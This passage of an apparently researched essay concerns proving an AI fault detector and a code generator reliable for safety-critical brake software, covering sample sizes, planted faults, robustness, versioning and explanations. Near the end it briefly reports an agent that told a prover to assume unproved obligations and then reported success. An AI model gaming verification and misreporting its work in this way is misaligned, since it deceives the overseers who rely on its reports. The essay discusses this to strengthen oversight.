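If the detector misses one fault, the team needs about 4,740 faults in total to support the claim that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000. Good detectors will often fail the stricter test, which allows no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 2,995 faults.

A team might reasonably choose a weaker target, such as a detector that misses no more wrong limits than the team's own reviewers do. If the reviewers miss one in 20, testing the detector on 59 faults could be enough to show that it meets this target. But the team would first have to measure how often its reviewers miss wrong limits, and few teams have done so.

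Published tests are far too small to show that a model meets the stricter target. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 114 faulty hardware modules, written in Verilog, and a correct version of each. Eleven models missed at most 3.5% of the faults, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none. Missing none of 114 faults shows only that its miss rate is probably below 2.6%.

Real faults are hard to collect in such numbers. If one function in 500 has a wrong limit, the team would have to search about 1.5 million functions to find 2,995. It will have to plant most of the faults, and planted faults may be too easy to detect. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both kinds, the models missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). If the same ratio held for brake code, a detector that missed 1 in 1,000 planted faults would miss about 3 in 1,000 real ones. The team could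 reduce this problem by using wrong limits that programmers and generators have produced, and by comparing the detector's results on real and planted faults.

Thirty copies of one faulty function with different variable names don't count as thirty faults, because a detector that misses one copy will probably miss others. The labels also have to be right, because one mislabelled function could make a sound detector fail a test that allows no misses. Mahmud found that six of the 120 modules originally labelled faulty were correct and had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the apparent misses.

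The team should count a wrong limit as found only if the detector identifies that limit, since an alert about something else may lead a developer to change the wrong line. In Mahmud's study, 94% of the correct alerts named the real defect, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules and correctly explained only 41%.

### Which code counts as representative

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) bases reliability claims on the operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. For the detector, the profile would describe the length and coding style of the functions in the brake project, who or what wrote them, and which kinds of limit they contain. The 2,995 faulty functions should match this profile.

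Results can be very different on other code. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested five language models as code reviewers. Their F1 score was 0.847 on artificial examples but 0.066 on real proposed changes. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review systems on 174 changes to open-source Python projects, each of which had introduced a known defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects.

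Mahmud's models did much better, probably in part because each module came with a specification and the model only had to judge whether the module met it. The brake function is more like those modules than like a large change to a Python project. But if the team later used the same detector on changes spread across many files, the figures from short functions would no longer support its claim.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that review agents should assist people rather than decide whether to accept code. Their results also show why a team shouldn't judge a detector by the quality of its comments. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found only 8.1% of the known defects, even though 78% of its comments were useful.

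### Harmless edits and blind spots

A detector that finds a wrong limit in one version of a function may miss it in another. *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors get worse when someone renames variables, reorders code or changes the formatting. *SoK* (2025) found little correlation between accuracy and robustness, so the team has to test robustness separately, even if a detector is highly accurate on unaltered code.

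An assurance case could copy the test design used by Lu and colleagues. They applied 26 kinds of harmless edit to self-contained test programs to produce 100 altered versions. Two of the researchers marked the lines that caused each vulnerability, and the edits left those lines unchanged. The test covered the models' reasoning as well as their verdicts. For the brake function, the team could rename `limit_brake_request`, add code that never runs, or swap the order of the first two tests, leaving the comparison with 101 in place each time.

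Some detectors do well on such tests. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, UniXcoder's performance fell by only 0.1% on average after harmless edits. But gains and losses can cancel out in an average, so the team should count every fault that the detector found before an edit and missed afterwards.

Missed faults also tend to cluster in particular types. The models in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* found almost no cases of two common performance faults, one of which is code that queries a database separately for every item in a list. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) likewise examines how wrongly accepted code concentrates in particular types of bug. A detector for wrong limits might handle constants well but fail when a limit comes from another file or the units change.

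The large test is weaker at finding such blind spots than you might expect from its size. If the 2,995 faults are spread evenly over ten kinds, each kind has about 299 examples, so a clean result supports a miss rate of at most 1 in 100 for each kind, instead of 1 in 1,000. The team can run a larger test for the kinds that matter most, or have people review them.

Running the detector several times won't remove a blind spot. Mahmud had three commercial models judge each module five times and took the majority verdict. All five verdicts agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, and no model's accuracy improved.

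### Versions, training data and records

All these results come from one version of the detector, so the result on the 2,995 faults may no longer hold after an update. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists updates outside the owner's control among the reasons traditional safety cases are not enough for AI systems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes certification processes in which a change to the system triggers a new safety evaluation.

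The prompt counts as part of a detector's version because changing it can change the detector's performance. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when the prompt asked it to trace the logic and give its reason before its verdict. An equally small edit could make a detector worse.

Repeating the test takes little work once the team has the faults, but the team shouldn't keep trying versions until one passes. Each version that misses exactly 1 fault in 1,000 has a 5% chance of a clean result, so if the team tries 20 of them, about one will pass by luck. The faults also stop being a useful test if the vendor trains a later version on them.

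For the same reason, the team needs to know what data the detector was trained on. If a test function was in that data, the detector may recognise the function but fail to find similar faults elsewhere. A vendor might supply a list of sources and dates, and the team could search those sources for near copies of its test functions. If the vendor won't disclose its data, the team can test the detector on faults from its own unpublished code that date from after the model's training. McDermid and colleagues add that the people who chose the training data should be able to explain their choice, which explanations of the model's outputs cannot do.

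The log is for investigating failures. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* lists accident investigation among the uses of explanations, and McDermid and colleagues name investigators, regulators and insurers among the people who may want them. If a car with a wrong limit leaves the factory, an investigator will need the exact text the detector received, the prompt, the settings, the version and the full output. With these and the stored model, she can rerun the detector on the same function, and then on altered copies.

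### Testing the explanations and the people

With planted faults, the team can run a deletion test of the highlighting on code like the project's. It is harder to show that highlighting reveals a bad cue that nobody suspected. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to rely on planted cues, such as a blurred background, and tested three types of explanation. None was effective when the user didn't know what to look for. Attribution scores also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a cue when it did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some methods may reveal unknown cues. It compares the explanations of models that have learned a cue with those of models that haven't.

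A team with access to the weights could run a similar comparison. It would fine-tune two copies of the detector, one of them on data in which only sound functions contain the comment `/* checked */`. Engineers who don't know about the comment would then look at highlighting from both copies and try to identify the copy that had learned a bad cue, and the cue itself. If they did no better than chance, a display without suspicious highlights would be no evidence that the original detector is free of bad cues.

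The team also has to test its reviewers, and the test must include wrong verdicts, which the code review experiment by Gao and colleagues did not. The team could add faulty functions with a "pass" verdict to the reviewers' normal work, and withdraw any that they accept before the code goes further. If the team adds 59 such functions and the reviewers catch them all, it can claim with 95% confidence that they would accept fewer than 1 in 20 functions of this kind. Half of the reviewers should see explanations and half should not. The wrong verdicts should be as rare as they would be in ordinary work.

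This test should also measure false alarms. Mahmud's models wrongly rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which missed no faults, rejected 13%. People who see many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones, or they may act on a false one. If the brake function were correct and the detector reported that the limit should be 101, a trusting developer could introduce the fault that the detector was meant to find.

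### A shorter list for a generator

If a generator writes the brake function and the team verifies the code, most of this evidence is unnecessary. The assessor would need to see that:

- a person has compared the contract with the requirement;
- the proof covers every way in which the function can finish, and a person has approved each assumption and exclusion;
- the expected test results come from the requirement, not from the generated code;
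- tests on the real hardware cover timing and the function's connections to the rest of the controller;
- the generator could not change the contract, the tests or the proof settings;
- the project's records identify the generated code, with the model version and the prompt.

The list omits a miss rate because the assurance case doesn't depend on how often the generator is right. The records should still include the generator's version. If the team later learns that one version tends to write off-by-one limits, it can find every function that version wrote and check how well the verification covered such mistakes.

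A token-level explanation is optional here. It might show that the generator gave little weight to "0 to 100" in the prompt, which would be a reason to recheck the limits, but the proof has to cover them anyway.

### Could a token-level explanation carry a claim alone?

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, suggest a useful way to test this. Before asking whether an explanation is accurate, they ask whether it is the kind of thing that the claim requires. They derived 19 criteria from four standards and guidance documents that apply to machine learning in self-driving cars, and scored six explanation methods. SHAP fully met four criteria, partly met six and failed nine. For example, hazard analysis calls for a chain of causes and effects, and SHAP produces a ranked list. A better SHAP would produce a better list. (All of the paper's authors work at NVIDIA,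 and they scored the methods themselves.)

By the same test, even perfectly faithful scores cannot support the most important claims about the brake controller. The claim "The function never returns more than 100" is about the values the function can return, which the scores do not contain. The claim "The detector misses at most 1 in 1,000 wrong limits" is about a rate over many functions, while an explanation covers one output.

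Token-level explanations are more likely to support a claim about what the detector depends on, such as "the verdict on this function does not depend on its name", because their scores at least concern that dependence. However, Bilodeau and colleagues warn that, for methods such as SHAP, a zero score for part of the input does not generally mean that the output is insensitive to that part. A zero score for the name would therefore not establish the claim. Testing the detector on renamed copies of the function would support the claim directly, and the score would add almost nothing to that evidence.

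If the explanation method had a proven record, a zero score would be good evidence about a new function, but it could not support the claim without that record. A detector simple enough for an engineer to follow completely would not need such a record, because it would be its own explanation, but no current code model is that simple.

### What explanations do well

Explanations are more useful when a mistake in them does little harm. If the display suggests that the detector relies on the word `limit`, the team can check by renaming a few hundred functions. The check wastes some computing time if the display is misleading, but it could expose a weakness that did not show up in tests on the 2,995 faults, for instance because all the test functions had sensible names.

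Explanations that highlight parts of the code can also help a team choose which edits to test. A 300-line function has hundreds of names, constants and comparisons, and the team can't try every combination. It is sensible to start with the highlighted ones, provided that the team also tests some others. After an update, the team could compare the highlighting from the old and new versions and look first at the functions where it changed most. Gigiu proposes similar monitoring for medical systems after release. These checks would not replace the repeated test, but they might reveal a problem sooner.

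After the detector misses a fault, an investigator needs to find the cause, and a ranked list can narrow the search. Priyadershi and colleagues disturbed the camera images of a driving model, for example with fog or extra brightness. They examined cases where the model's planned path moved by more than a metre while its written reasoning stayed the same. SHAP ranked the disturbance responsible among its top five features in 52.9% of these cases. In one of the others, it ranked the cause, extra brightness, eighth. A method designed to find causes met or partly met all 19 criteria but did worse in one respect, finding an effect for only three of the seven kinds of disturbance. Priyadershi and colleagues conclude that SHAP can be a useful screen even where it can't serve as the main evidence.

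A screen that works about half the time is worth having if someone checks each result. Someone investigating a missed limit can do that by editing the function and rerunning the stored detector, whereas accident investigators can't repeat a road accident under different conditions.

### Inspecting selected evidence

An assurance case for one detector is manageable, but agents can produce more code, logs and intermediate steps than anyone can read. Aleti and colleagues propose "evidence-centric inspection", in which developers inspect selected evidence that they can rely on the output, instead of trying to inspect all of it. A developer would see whether the result fits the requirements, which decisions mattered and why, the agent's uncertainties, and how each piece of code traces back to a requirement.

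For a change to the brake controller, this could be a single page listing the contract, the proof result, every assumption and exclusion, the source of the tests, the files that the agent changed and the questions it left open. Token scores would rarely be worth including. A reviewer could read the page in minutes and easily check most of the entries.

The proposal comes from a vision paper without data, so nobody knows yet whether it would help developers make better decisions. Its weak point is that the agent selects what to report. Aleti and colleagues write that trustworthiness becomes partly a matter of what the system "chooses to reveal", but an agent that has made a mistake may not identify it as something to report. The agent in Philipp's project that told the prover to assume unproved obligations went on to report success. For safety-critical code, the team should therefore decide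 in advance what goes on the page, and tools that the agent can't alter should fill in as much of it as possible.

Aleti and colleagues also suggest continuing code review after release, with agents monitoring the software and developers treating the code as provisional. That may suit a website that can be corrected within minutes. But a driver whose brakes ignore a request of 101 can't wait for monitoring to detect the fault, so the evidence for the brake function has to be complete before the car leaves the factory.
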